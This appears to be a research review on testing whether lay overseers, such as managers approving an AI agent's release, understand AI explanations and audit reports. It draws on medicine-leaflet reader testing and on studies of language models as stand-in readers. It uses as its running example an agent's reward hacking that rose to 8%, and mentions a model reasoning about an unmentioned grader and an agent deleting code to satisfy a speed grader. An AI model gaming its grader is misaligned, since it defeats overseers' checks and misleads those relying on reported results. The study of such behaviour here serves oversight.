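Natural language autoencoders produce longer descriptions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes how one model turns a snapshot of another model's internal activity into text, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activity from the text alone. The two are trained to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. Researchers already use these descriptions in audits before a model's release. While training Claude Opus 4.8, for example,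 they found cases where the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. A manager who has to approve a release might well want to know about such cases.

The training in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) does not reward descriptions for being clear to people. The model that writes a description and the model that reads it both start as copies of the model under study, so a phrase can work for the reading model even if it would puzzle a person.

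The descriptions also contain false claims, and ordinary training does not make these less frequent. Bazzani and Mossing reduced them by adding a short final phase in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which would give a lay overseer fewer false statements but also less information.

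Another approach would let readers ask about what an explanation leaves out. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models that answer questions in plain language about another model's internal activity. The manager could ask one whether the agent was thinking about its grader, but would first need to know that agents have graders and that this might matter.

No study appears to have tested whether lay readers understand these descriptions. The human evaluations that Feldhus and Kopf list mostly concern qualities such as correctness, plausibility and readability. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tested how people interpret feature descriptions, but recruited practitioners who might use them at work. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) recruited about 440 people from a general online platform, but they wrote their own descriptions of features in image models instead of reading generated ones.

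### Audit reports

Models also carry out audits and write up the results. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes automated audits in which an auditor model tries to provoke bad behaviour, such as sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests, in a target model, and judge models score the target's behaviour. The results can depend on the context the auditor receives, which a board member who sees only the final score would not know.

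In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses several AI agents to audit shopping chatbots while keeping people involved. One agent suggests ways to provoke a failure, another flags possible failures in the chatbot's replies, a third drafts reports, and a fourth combines them into a dashboard for the company's staff.

The human auditors were supposed to make the final judgements, but the 71 people who tried the system often accepted the drafts with little change, so they may well have missed whatever the drafts left out. Four responsible AI professionals then reviewed the combined results and wanted more than a summary of the failures. They asked how much the audit had covered, how the findings had come about, and whether a successful attack would still work after a fix.

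Most of these questions are about limits, which lay readers are especially likely to miss. The professionals knew from experience what to ask. Park and colleagues did not show the dashboard to anyone without that experience, such as a board member deciding whether to launch the chatbot.

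## How to measure what a naive reader understood

The engineers could check whether their sentence about the grader works by showing it to a few people and seeing what they understand. They would need suitable readers and a test that detects missing information as well as difficult wording.

### Who counts as naive

A naive reader is a test reader who resembles the intended lay overseer and whom nobody has told what the explanation should convey. In practice, there are four conditions:

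- **The reader matches the overseer.** For the engineers' sentence, that means managers who approve products, preferably at other companies. For a letter to rejected loan applicants, it means people who apply for loans, including some who find official letters difficult.
- **The reader knows little about AI, and the tester has checked.** Using a chatbot at work doesn't disqualify anyone, since the real manager may well use one too.
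- **The reader has not come across the material.** They have seen no drafts and attended no meetings about it.
- **The reader tests each explanation only once.** A revised version needs new readers.

A job title is a poor guide to what someone knows about AI, but a quiz can change how they read the explanation. Someone who has just answered a question about graders, for example, will look out for that word. The quiz should therefore use AI terms that don't appear in the explanation, or come after the comprehension test.

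Colleagues from sales or accounts, the engineers' obvious choice, are poor test readers. Even if they have no AI training, they have probably heard people complain about reward hacking, and they know whether the company is keen to release the agent. Someone who tested an earlier draft is no better, because they have seen the questions and may have worked out the answers. If they understand the new draft, it may be because they read the old one.

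### Can professionals predict the problems?

Two studies suggest that professional writers can't replace test readers, even though judging texts on behalf of other people is part of their job. In *Expert judgements versus reader feedback* (1996), 15 technical writers tried to identify the problems that readers would have with a public information brochure, and 30 people from its target audience also evaluated it. The writers predicted only a small proportion of the readers' problems and rarely agreed with one another. In *The evaluation of text quality* (Lentz and De Jong, 1997), technical writers and specialists in the subject or the audience predicted, on average, less than 15% of the problems that readers had reported with a government brochure about alcohol.

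Other studies found figures between 60% and 100%. Elling and Lentz, in *De voorspellende kracht van het CCC-model* ("The predictive power of the CCC model"), point out that the methods differed. Some studies gave the experts checklists, and some pooled everything a group of experts found. One gave experts credit for underlining a passage that had troubled readers, even if the experts had a different problem in mind.

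Elling and Lentz ran their own test of how well experts predict readers' problems, using the leaflet for cinnarizine, a medicine for dizziness and travel sickness. They compared the predictions with 28 problems that readers had with the leaflet. Wrong answers in a comprehension test had confirmed 17 of these, and at least six readers had mentioned each of the other 11. The experts were 32 advanced students and graduates in communication studies, who could win a prize for the best predictions. On average, each found about two of the 28 problems. The 18 who had learned to use a checklist did no better than the other 14.

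Groups did better than individuals. Together, the group of 18 found 20 of the problems, and the group of 14 found 16. But the larger group also listed 110 other problems, and a company would have no way of knowing which to take seriously.

This is a good reason not to rely on an editor, but it isn't clear evidence of the curse of knowledge. The experts specialised in texts, not medicines, so they may have known little more about cinnarizine than the readers did. They also didn't assume that readers would understand everything, since they predicted plenty of problems, though mostly not the ones on the list. That fits Tullis and Feder's suggestion that people lack good clues about what others know. Showing experts the problems may not be enough either. In *Anticipating reader problems*, Lentz and De Jong (2005) asked experts to judge how likely and severe particular reader problems were, and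 identified six mental shortcuts that may distract experts from the reader.

### How companies test medicine leaflets

Medicine leaflets have the most established system of reader testing. For medicines authorised in the EU since the end of October 2005, the leaflet must reflect consultations with the patients it is for. The law doesn't prescribe a method, but the European Commission's 2009 readability guideline (copy from the Kosovo Medicines Agency, 2025) describes one in detail.

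An interviewer questions one participant at a time for up to 45 minutes, asking 12 to 15 questions about the leaflet. The participant has to find the relevant information, explain it in their own words, and say what they would do. After a pilot with three to six people, the company tests and revises the leaflet until a group of ten does well, then tests the final version on ten more.

The participants should be people who can imagine needing the medicine. The guideline excludes doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and recommends including people who don't work with written documents or who find them difficult. It also tells companies not to test anyone twice.

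The guideline requires 90% of participants to find the information, and 90% of those to show that they understand it. That is 81% overall, which the guideline sets at 16 out of 20 people. Each question must reach this mark separately. This is a sensible rule for AI explanations too, because a good average could hide that nobody understood the most important limit.

A pass is still fairly weak evidence. If only 70% of patients could answer a question, there would be about a 24% chance that at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen patients got it right.

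*User test*, a presentation by Sherwood, an assessor at Sweden's medicines agency, advises against questions that people can answer with yes, no or "talk to your doctor". For AI, the equivalent of "talk to your doctor" is "ask the engineers", which is a reasonable answer to almost any question but doesn't show that the manager has understood anything. Sherwood also warns that a reader who hasn't complained is not necessarily satisfied.

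*European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (2013) used the same method on a text closer to an AI report, a summary of how the European Medicines Agency decided to approve a medicine. It tested the summary with 40 members of the public in four rounds of ten.

The method starts from what the leaflet contains, so asking someone to find one piece of information can't reveal that another is missing. This weakness matters less for medicines, where the law and official templates largely determine what a leaflet must cover, than for the engineers, who have no such template.

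The system may change. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, the Commission has recommended more rounds of testing, focused on content instead of layout. *Update of the QRD template* (Buch, 2025) presents the European Medicines Agency's plan to add a key information section to leaflets and test it with users. A reform of EU medicines law enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of it won't apply until December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

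### Eight ways to test one sentence

The review *Reader-focused text evaluation* (1997) distinguishes between verifying that a text works and troubleshooting it, which need different measures. The table applies eight of these measures to the sentence "The agent's reward hacking rose to 8% after RL because the grader was under-specified."

| Measure | Sample item | Omissions it can detect | Omissions it tends to miss |
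|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of clarity | "How clear was this message, from 1 to 7?" | Unexplained terms, but not which ones | Any that the reader doesn't notice |
| Readability formula | Flesch-Kincaid grade: 12.6 | None directly | All five kinds |
| Comprehension question | "What did the agent do more often after its training?" | Any kind that the tester thinks to ask about | Any kind that the tester overlooks |
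| Retelling | "How would you explain this to another manager?" | Terms and steps, and limits if the reader overgeneralises | Comparison figures and consequences that the reader simply doesn't mention |
| Thinking aloud | "Say what goes through your mind as you read." | Terms, and guesses about what the 8% means | Limits |
| Reader's questions | "What else would you need to know before deciding?" | Terms, consequences and obvious comparison figures | Limits that the reader doesn't suspect |
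| Prediction | "The agent has to speed up a program, and its grader measures only speed. What might it do?" | Terms and steps | Comparison figures and consequences |
| Decision | "Would you approve the release or delay it, and why?" | Any kind that affects the reader's choice or reasons | Any kind, if the reader reaches the right decision by luck |

The readability formula counts "8%" as one three-syllable word. If the engineers replaced "under-specified" with "loose", the grade would fall from 12.6 to 9.3, but all the gaps would remain.

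The prediction item tests simulatability, which is whether a reader can use the explanation to predict what the agent will do. A good answer would be that the agent might delete parts of the program to make it run faster. This report covers the findings of prediction studies with the evidence on overseers' decisions.

#### What readers don't notice

Testers can ask readers to think aloud or to pose questions without knowing what the explanation is missing. If a manager says "8%, so it works 92% of the time" while reading, the engineers learn of a misunderstanding they might never have thought to ask about. Readers also complain freely about missing information. Elling and Lentz report that when people marked good and bad passages in a Dutch tax brochure for young workers, about half of the problems they raised were about insufficient information.

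But readers can only report the problems they notice. Pander Maat and Lentz, in *Waarom het lezersprotocol zo'n goede methode is om begrips-problemen op te sporen* ("Why the reader protocol is such a good method for detecting comprehension problems"), measured how many they miss. They asked people to comment on a medicine leaflet using one of three methods, then gave them an unannounced comprehension test. Each group had 15 people, most of them highly educated. One question was whether someone sensitive to red iron oxide could take a certain tablet. To answer it, readers had to combine the warning about ingredients with the list of ingredients elsewhere in the leaflet.

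| Leaflet | Method | Wrong or "don't know" answers | Reader had flagged the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teveten, for high blood pressure | Thinking aloud | 78 | 22% |
| Teveten | Marking good and bad passages | 93 | 9% |
| Cinnarizine | Thinking aloud | 117 | 18% |
| Cinnarizine | Typing comments on a screen | 116 | 13% |

Even with the best method, readers had flagged fewer than a quarter of the things they later got wrong. When they reported that something was hard to understand, they got the related question wrong only about half the time. Thinking aloud was still useful for locating problems, because the questions that most people got wrong tended to concern the passages that most people had flagged. The other two methods showed almost no such connection. Pander Maat and Lentz recommend always adding a comprehension test.

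In a follow-up experiment with 48 students, those who could comment after every sentence made 292 negative comments, while those who commented after each paragraph made 170. Reading the text aloud made no difference. The engineers should therefore let the manager comment on a report sentence by sentence, although some of the students' extra comments were jokes.

It may also help to give readers a task. Pander Maat and Lentz note that Karen Schriver, whose transcripts of struggling readers helped students spot omissions, was fairly pessimistic about having readers think aloud without one. In a small study by Dieli that they also cite, readers without a task revealed more problems with particular passages, while readers with a task revealed more about whether the whole text was usable. The natural task for the manager is to decide about the release.

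The order of the measures matters if one reader completes several. The question about the program that needs speeding up reveals that the agent exploits its grader, so anything the reader says afterwards is less informative. It makes sense to ask for the decision first, then for the reader's own questions and a retelling, and about specific facts last. Thinking aloud is best left to a separate group, since it may make people read more carefully than usual.

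### Why ratings are weak evidence

People can find an explanation more satisfying because it includes information that explains nothing. So asking them how good an explanation is, though the quickest way to test it, can give misleading results.

In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations of psychological findings more satisfying. One of the findings was the curse of knowledge. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants read versions that also attributed the effect to brain circuits in the frontal lobe, an irrelevant detail. Across all the findings, such additions made novices and neuroscience students more satisfied with the bad explanations, but had no such effect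 on experts.

*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment online with 430 people, who rated explanations from −3 to 3. People with little expertise again gave higher ratings to explanations that included irrelevant neuroscience, and the effect disappeared as expertise increased. The paper also cites an analysis of 60 earlier experiments, with about 13,800 participants, which found a small but reliable effect among laypeople.

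The effect doesn't occur with every explanation. Over 14 years, Väth and colleagues had also given the item about the curse of knowledge to 887 biology and biochemistry students in class. On a scale from −2 to 2, the students rated the good explanation 0.83 on average without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it. In the online experiment, people with comparable education responded similarly to this item.

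Another result is at least as worrying for anyone who wants to use ratings as a test. In the online experiment, good explanations scored 0.89 on average, and bad ones, which explained nothing, scored 0.20. People rated the good explanations only slightly higher, and the finding being explained affected ratings roughly as much as the quality of the explanation did.

If technical detail has a similar effect in AI explanations, the engineers could make their sentence more satisfying to some managers by adding that "policy-gradient updates amplified the behaviour". In a study by Ehsan and colleagues, some online workers took unlabelled figures as a sign of intelligence, which suggests that this is possible. A rating can still be useful alongside a comprehension test, because together they identify readers who give a text 6 out of 7 but answer most of the questions wrongly, and these readers are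 unlikely to ask for help.

### Building the answer key

Comprehension questions can detect any kind of omission, but only if somebody thinks of the right questions. If the engineers write them, they will probably ask about what their sentence already covers, for example "Why did reward hacking rise?" A manager can answer "because the grader was under-specified" without understanding what that means. The engineers would mark this as correct, and the curse of knowledge would have affected the test as well as the explanation.

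The leaflet guideline prevents part of this. Companies must word the questions differently from the leaflet, ask them in a different order, and write down the expected answers beforehand. But the guideline also suggests that the person who wrote the leaflet help write the questions. An AI company should avoid this, because there is no official list of contents to correct the author's idea of what matters.

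Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, a position paper, suggest agreeing on what people should learn from an AI explanation when working out their needs, and using the same objectives to evaluate it. For an overseer, the decision can supply those objectives:

1. Someone other than the author lists the manager's options, such as approving the release, delaying it, or approving it for some customers only.
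2. Managers who have made similar decisions, and have not seen the explanation, say what would make them choose one option over another. They might name the harm to customers, the trend, and the time a fix would take.
3. People who know AI but don't work on the project add facts that a manager wouldn't know to ask about, such as which tasks the tests covered.
4. The engineers supply the true answers, including "nobody knows" where that is the case.
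5. The tester turns each fact into a question in everyday language and decides which answers to accept, before anyone takes the test.

The third step brings experts back in, and they may have blind spots of their own. But here they only suggest facts and don't judge whether a manager would understand them. The managers can strike out any fact the experts add that makes no difference to the decision.

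Some of the questions are deliberately impossible to answer from the explanation. Readers should be able to reply "I can't tell from this", and the tester should count those replies separately from wrong answers. Suppose the question is how often the agent cheats on tasks other than coding, which the engineers haven't tested. A manager who says "I can't tell" has noticed the gap and can ask about it, while one who says "8%" has formed a false belief and probably won't ask.

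The decision is harder to mark, since well-informed managers can disagree about whether a three-week delay is worthwhile. The tester can instead check whether the manager's reasons for the decision are true. A manager who delays the release because "hackers broke in" has misunderstood the sentence, even if a delay is the right choice.

### Two comparison groups

One comparison group should answer the same questions without seeing the explanation, knowing only that the company wants to release an AI agent. Without this comparison, if 70% of managers who read the explanation know why altered tests could harm customers, we can't tell whether they learned it from the explanation or worked it out from the question.

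A second group should consist of experts who read the same explanation. They should understand AI but not know the project, because an engineer from the team would remember last month's figure and not notice that it is missing. These invented results show how the groups help to diagnose a problem:

| Question | No explanation | Naive readers | Outside experts | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
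| What did the agent do more often after its training? | 5% | 25% | 95% | The explanation relies on knowledge that only experts have. |
| How often did it do this before? | 0% | 0% | 0% | The figure is missing for everyone. |
| How could altered tests harm a customer? | 70% | 70% | 95% | Most people can work this out, and the explanation doesn't help the rest. |

The curse of knowledge would produce the first pattern, but so would an engineer who knew the manager wouldn't understand and didn't bother to explain. The second looks more like haste or a wish to hide the trend, unless the engineers were so used to last month's figure that they thought everyone knew it.

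Leaflet testers use expert groups differently. *The practical application of readability user tests* (2007) recommends trying the same questionnaire on two groups with different medical knowledge or reading backgrounds, and considers the questionnaire valid only if those differences have little influence on the results. This suits a company that wants to find a leaflet's difficult passages regardless of whom it recruits. A questionnaire on which experts and managers always scored the same would be useless to the engineers, because the gap between the two groups' scores shows how much prior knowledge their explanation requires.

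## Whether language models can stand in for naive readers

Testing an explanation with human readers is slow, and every new draft needs new people. A language model can answer comprehension questions in seconds and start afresh with every draft, so companies may want to use one as a stand-in reader.

This plan is flawed because the model may already know what the explanation leaves out. If the engineers show it their sentence and ask what the agent did more often after training, it will probably answer, correctly, that the agent found ways to score well without doing the job. The sentence doesn't contain that information, but the model learned what "reward hacking" means from its own training. Its good score therefore hides an omission that would keep a manager from understanding the sentence.

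### Right answers without the explanation

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested how much models use explanations when acting as readers. They worked with classifiers, models that sort texts into categories, including one that named people's occupations from short biographies. Another model, the simulator, had to predict the classifier's answers for new texts. In some conditions it first received explanations and examples of the classifier's answers, while in the barest it received only the task and the category names.

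Poché and colleagues chose the test texts so that the classifier was wrong about half of them, so a simulator that always named the correct category would have scored 0.5. In the barest condition, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because the same texts mislead both models.

For three of the four simulators, explanations raised the scores only slightly, and the fourth showed the opposite pattern. The content of the explanations also made little difference. For the category "dentist", one method produced keywords such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while another produced "Scholarship" and "Professor". On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one simulator averaged 0.712 with keywords from either method.

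If one of these biographies describes someone who replaces hip joints, the simulator can answer "surgeon" because that is the obvious occupation, even if it has no information about the classifier.

Researchers can block this shortcut by renaming the categories Class_0, Class_1 and Class_2, so that the simulator has to infer what each label means. But Poché and colleagues found that this creates another shortcut. They tested an explanation that only linked Class_0 with the word "surgeon", without indicating what in a biography makes the classifier choose that label. It scored higher than every real method they compared it with. Once the simulator has this link, it can go back to naming the obvious occupation.

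These simulators were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and they answered without reasoning first. A larger model might make better use of an explanation, but it would also have more knowledge of its own and so need the explanation less. Explanations helped most when the simulators had to distinguish similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, which they did poorly without help. Poché and colleagues therefore recommend testing with new or difficult material.

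Parts of the engineers' report are new to any model. No model's training text contains the rate at which this agent reward hacked before it was trained, so a stand-in can only guess it. A stand-in is therefore more likely to overlook a missing definition, since it may already know the term, than a missing comparison figure. Human readers tend to do the opposite, because they notice unfamiliar words more easily than missing facts about the project.

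### Asking a model to play a novice

Language models that play a character often use information the character can't have, and they do much the same when they play someone who knows little. Telling a model to read like a manager without AI training may therefore not make it a naive reader.

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, who had answered questions about short texts. They told six models to answer like a typical fifth-grader, who might make mistakes. The pupils they used for comparison answered 68.7% of their questions correctly on average. The models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%, and one of the most capable models scored highest.

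Balog and Bakken then limited what the models could remember. In one version, the model read the text, wrote down at most four facts, and then had to answer from its notes without access to the text. In another, it saw each question before writing down at most two facts for it. These are the results for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, which came closest to the pupils' average. The correlation is 1 if the same questions are hard for both groups, and 0 if there is no connection.

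| Compared with the pupils | Gap in average score | Correlation in which questions are hard |
|---|---|---|
| Other real pupils | 2.6 points | 0.90 |
| Model with the instruction only | 28.5 points | 0.29 |
| Model limited to four facts per text | 3.1 points | 0.30 |
| Model limited to two facts per question | 23.8 points | 0.45 |

The four-fact limit almost eliminated the gap in average scores, but the model and the pupils still struggled with different questions. This is a serious weakness, because someone testing an explanation mainly needs to know which parts readers will misunderstand. Choosing the facts at random worked about as well, which suggests the model did worse because it had less information, not because it read like a child.

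This method also addresses a different problem from the manager's. A manager can easily remember the engineers' sentence but doesn't know what a grader is. Limiting a model's memory may make it lose the sentence, but doesn't remove any of its general knowledge.

#### Knowledge that slips out

In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied competence leakage, in which a model playing a novice uses knowledge the novice is supposed to lack. They examined conversations in which teachers practised on simulated pupils, each with a detailed profile of what the pupil knew and misunderstood. Human reviewers had found at least one departure from the profile in each of the 130 conversations selected. Most often, the pupil was too competent. In a lesson on subtraction, 67% of the departures involved knowledge or methods beyond the profile. In another 12%, the pupil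 showed too much insight, for example by recognising its own misconception.

Xu and colleagues then tested five model configurations on some of the questions that had caused leaks. GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original leaks, departed from the subtraction profile in 62% of attempts when given only the teacher's question. When the preceding conversation was included, the rate rose to between 70% and 90%, depending on the format. A model may therefore be a less reliable stand-in when it thinks aloud or is interviewed at length than when it answers a single question.

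More capable models generally leaked less in this study, although more reasoning effort did not help consistently. This seems to contradict Balog and Bakken, who found that the most capable models were among the least realistic. The instructions may explain the difference. A capable model is better at following a detailed profile, but "act like a fifth-grader" provides little detail.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, argue that models cannot truly "unknow" anything. A model can only avoid a method it has learned, and the method still influences its reasoning, whereas a pupil who has never learned the method can't use it. Training also pushes models to answer correctly and fix their own mistakes. Yuan and colleagues present this as an argument, not an experimental result. They want developers to specify what a simulated learner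 knows, where its errors come from and how it changes, ideally using data from real learners.

Such a specification might give a simulated manager an understanding of product releases but not of reinforcement learning. However, an engineer writing it who overestimates what managers know will include too much. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) proposes having a supervising model decide which facts the simulated person may use, but that model would also have to estimate what people know.

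#### Checking for leaks

Asking a stand-in model whether it knows a term is not a good check of whether it will respond like a naive reader. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models play survey respondents who had never heard of some real items, such as psyllium husk, a food supplement. Two models denied knowing the items in all 96 questions each was asked. But in a separate experiment, five models rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than invented items with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb". Real people might also prefer the real names because they sound more natural, and the study had no human comparison group to test this.

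The engineers could adapt this method by replacing "RL" in their sentence with an invented abbreviation, such as "QV". If the stand-in can describe the training only when it sees "RL", the description comes from its own knowledge. The check would work less well for "reward hacking", because the ordinary meanings of "reward" and "hacking" give human readers a clue too.

#### Training on real people

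Models imitate people better after training on records of what those people did. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records from many learners and then adapted it to individual ones. In chess, the adapted models predicted 51% of a player's moves, while GPT-5.4 predicted 23% when playing the role of that player. They also did better in English writing and mathematics.

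To do this for managers, a company would first need records of many managers answering questions about AI explanations, which only tests with people can provide. Yang and colleagues note that collecting such data from real users typically takes months or years.

### Strong and weak readers disagree

The choice of model can reverse the result of a test, so using a less capable model in place of a less knowledgeable reader is not as easy as it might seem.

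In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in models and edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". A good explanation of the error should let a reader predict that renaming the inputs will fix it.

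Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to explain their own behaviour in this way. Five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, predicted whether particular edits would change the behaviour. Each simulator received the original conversation, either with or without the explanation. The explanations made no difference before the training, but afterwards they made the weak simulators more accurate and the strong ones less accurate.

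The new explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. The strong simulators already predicted well from the conversation alone, so a wrong explanation could make their predictions worse. A developer who used only a weak simulator would have concluded that the training had worked.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) deliberately used weak readers, giving two small models the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning and having them finish the problem. The stronger model scored higher the more often the small models reached the right answer, averaged over beginnings of different lengths. Of the 12 stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems (81%) but came 11th on this measure. Kimi-K2-Thinking solved 70% and came first.

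This resembles the curse of knowledge only slightly. A very able model might skip steps that a weaker reader needs, but the stronger models were reasoning towards an answer, not explaining it to a reader, so misjudging a reader's knowledge can't be the cause. Length also matters, because small models tended to do better with longer reasoning.

In mathematics, small models also judged the correctness of reasoning better when it came from models that scored well on this measure. For graduate-level science questions, the advantage disappeared after Roytburg and colleagues accounted for length. They suggest that the small models lacked the necessary facts and that the reasoning could not make up for this.

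Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning a small model can follow may not be clear to people. A small model probably knows what "RL" stands for but may struggle to combine several facts into a decision, whereas a manager is more likely to have the opposite difficulty.

### Scoring descriptions of features

Researchers already use language models as test readers on a large scale. They give a model a description of a feature, have it predict the feature's activity, and score the description by how accurate the prediction is. OpenAI researchers introduced this method in 2023 for individual neurons, with GPT-4 as the reader, and scored each description by the correlation between predicted and real activity.

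Researchers now also use simpler tests:

- **Detection** shows the scoring model a passage and asks whether the feature responds to anything in it.
- **Fuzzing** marks some of the words and asks whether they fit the description.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that switching to detection and open models cut costs about 150-fold. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a recent example of the practice, in which two models write descriptions and test each other's.

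A high score doesn't always show that the description was useful. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website about features. Models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A rule that ignored the descriptions and answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked was right 97.9% of the time. The rule worked because the site had trimmed most of the positive examples so that the feature's strongest response fell in the middle. The site had not stored the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them, but a rule that only counted marks did almost as well.

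Chen did not show that the scoring models used these shortcuts. Chen tested whether a scoring model used the descriptions at all by shuffling them, on text samples where position gave no clue. One model did use them, since its predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real activity when it had the correct descriptions and 0.01 when it had shuffled ones.

The scores can also depend on chance. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated such tests with different random examples. Average scores usually remained stable, but the ten best features from two draws often overlapped no more than they would by chance. Detection was the most stable method overall, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout. A company that uses a stand-in to choose between two drafts should therefore repeat the test with different questions before it trusts the ranking.

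### What a stand-in reader can do

When a language model stands in for a naive reader, its failures are more informative than its successes. If a model that can interpret the jargon can't work out from the report how often the agent cheated before its training, a manager probably can't either. But if the model can explain what the agent did, the engineers have learned little about whether a manager could, since the manager may not know the jargon.

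To find undefined terms, the engineers should ask the model to list every abbreviation, technical term and figure that the report doesn't explain, rather than ask it to play a manager. The list will include some words that managers know, but a person can quickly cross those out. It may also miss ordinary-looking words with a technical meaning, such as "grader", so an empty list doesn't mean that the report is ready. This screening takes little effort and lets the engineers save human readers for problems that are harder to find.

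If the engineers also want the stand-in to answer comprehension questions, they should have it answer the same questions with no report and again with a report on an unrelated incident. If its score barely changes, it is not relying on the original report, and its score is not evidence of that report's quality.

Using a stand-in to predict how well managers will understand a report requires a calibration check against human readers:

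1. The company prepares several reports in two versions, one with a definition or figure missing and one with it put back.
2. Separate groups of naive readers answer questions about each version.
3. The stand-in answers the same questions about both versions.
4. The company compares the answers question by question. Where the missing information makes a difference to people, it should make a similar difference to the stand-in.
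5. The company repeats the comparison with reports that it did not use to choose the model or write the prompt.

Average scores can be misleading because a stand-in can match naive readers' average while struggling with different questions. Suppose 95% of managers can name the 8% figure but only 25% can say what the agent did. A stand-in with a limited memory might name the figure in 40% of its attempts and say what the agent did in 80%. Both averages are 60%, but the stand-in's results would lead the engineers to emphasise the figure when they should be defining "reward hacking".

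Two groups of people won't agree perfectly on which questions are hard, so the stand-in should be judged against their level of agreement. In the study of Norwegian pupils, the correlation between two groups was 0.90, and no model exceeded 0.46. The company should also repeat the check whenever it changes the model or the prompt, because even a new layout can change how much a model leaks, as in Zhang's role-play experiments.

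## Whether the missing information changes overseers' decisions

The fourth premise is that readers do not fill in what an explanation leaves out, and so make worse decisions. Tests of medicine leaflets showed that readers report only a fraction of what they misunderstand. But an overseer might guess the missing information correctly or look it up, in which case the omission would do no harm.

### Three reactions to an omission

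Suppose three managers read "the agent's reward hacking rose to 8%" with no definition of reward hacking. The first doesn't know the term and asks the engineers. The second thinks of salespeople who book fake orders to get a bonus, and works out that the agent collects its reward without doing the job. The third assumes hackers attacked the agent and 8% of the attacks succeeded.

The first manager has noticed the omission, the second has correctly supplied the missing information, and the third has made a wrong assumption about it. The third reaction is the most dangerous for oversight. A wrong assumption feels much like a correct one because the sentence makes sense either way, so the third manager has no reason to question the engineers or delay the release.

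Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, provide the most direct evidence on how readers fill gaps. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score, one at a time:

- A feature importance chart showed how far each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the score.
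- A counterfactual explanation gave the smallest changes that would have produced a better score.
- A set of curves, called ICE curves, showed how the score would change if one fact changed and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, the participants answered the same four questions, including which facts had affected the score most. Each explanation contained the answers to only one or two of them. Participants generally understood the information they were given but rarely noticed when an answer was missing. All nine used the shape or steepness of the ICE curves to judge which facts had mattered most. A steep curve shows that the score would change a lot if the fact changed, which is different from how much the fact contributed to the present score. Seven of the nine made a similar mistake with the counterfactual explanation, assuming that the facts that needed to change were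 the most important.

Supplying the missing information did not reliably correct these mistakes. Participants who saw all three explanations together often stuck with the one they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered their questions with a more suitable explanation did little better, because it never told them that their earlier conclusion was unfounded. If the third manager asks how to bring the 8% down, the engineers could answer well without discovering that the manager is thinking of burglars.

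#### Guidance by conversation

Xuan and colleagues then built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that addresses this mistake. When the explanation on the screen doesn't contain the answer to someone's question, the chatbot tells them so, explains why, and then shows them one that does.

They tested it online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Some participants saw only a feature importance chart or ICE curves with a brief note. Others could also question the full Navigator or a reduced version that pointed out limits but supplied no further explanation. Everyone then took a test without the chatbot. For six of the ten questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation", and people gave that answer this often:

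| Help before the test | Feature importance chart | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Talking to a chatbot therefore corrected many readers, though users of the full version still missed more than a third of the limits. These users also did better on the questions that they could answer from the explanation, which suggests that they had learned to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, not just to choose "cannot tell" more often. They spent about six minutes longer on the study than people without a chatbot, so extra practice may account for some of the improvement.

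This study shows that readers form false beliefs when an explanation doesn't make its limits clear. The readers didn't have to approve or refuse anything, so the study doesn't show how often such beliefs lead to bad decisions.

### Imperfect explanations can still be useful

An explanation with gaps may be better than none. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this in two phases. In the first, readers saw a yes/no question and a language model's answer, and predicted how the model would answer a follow-up question. In the second, they also saw the model's explanation of its first answer.

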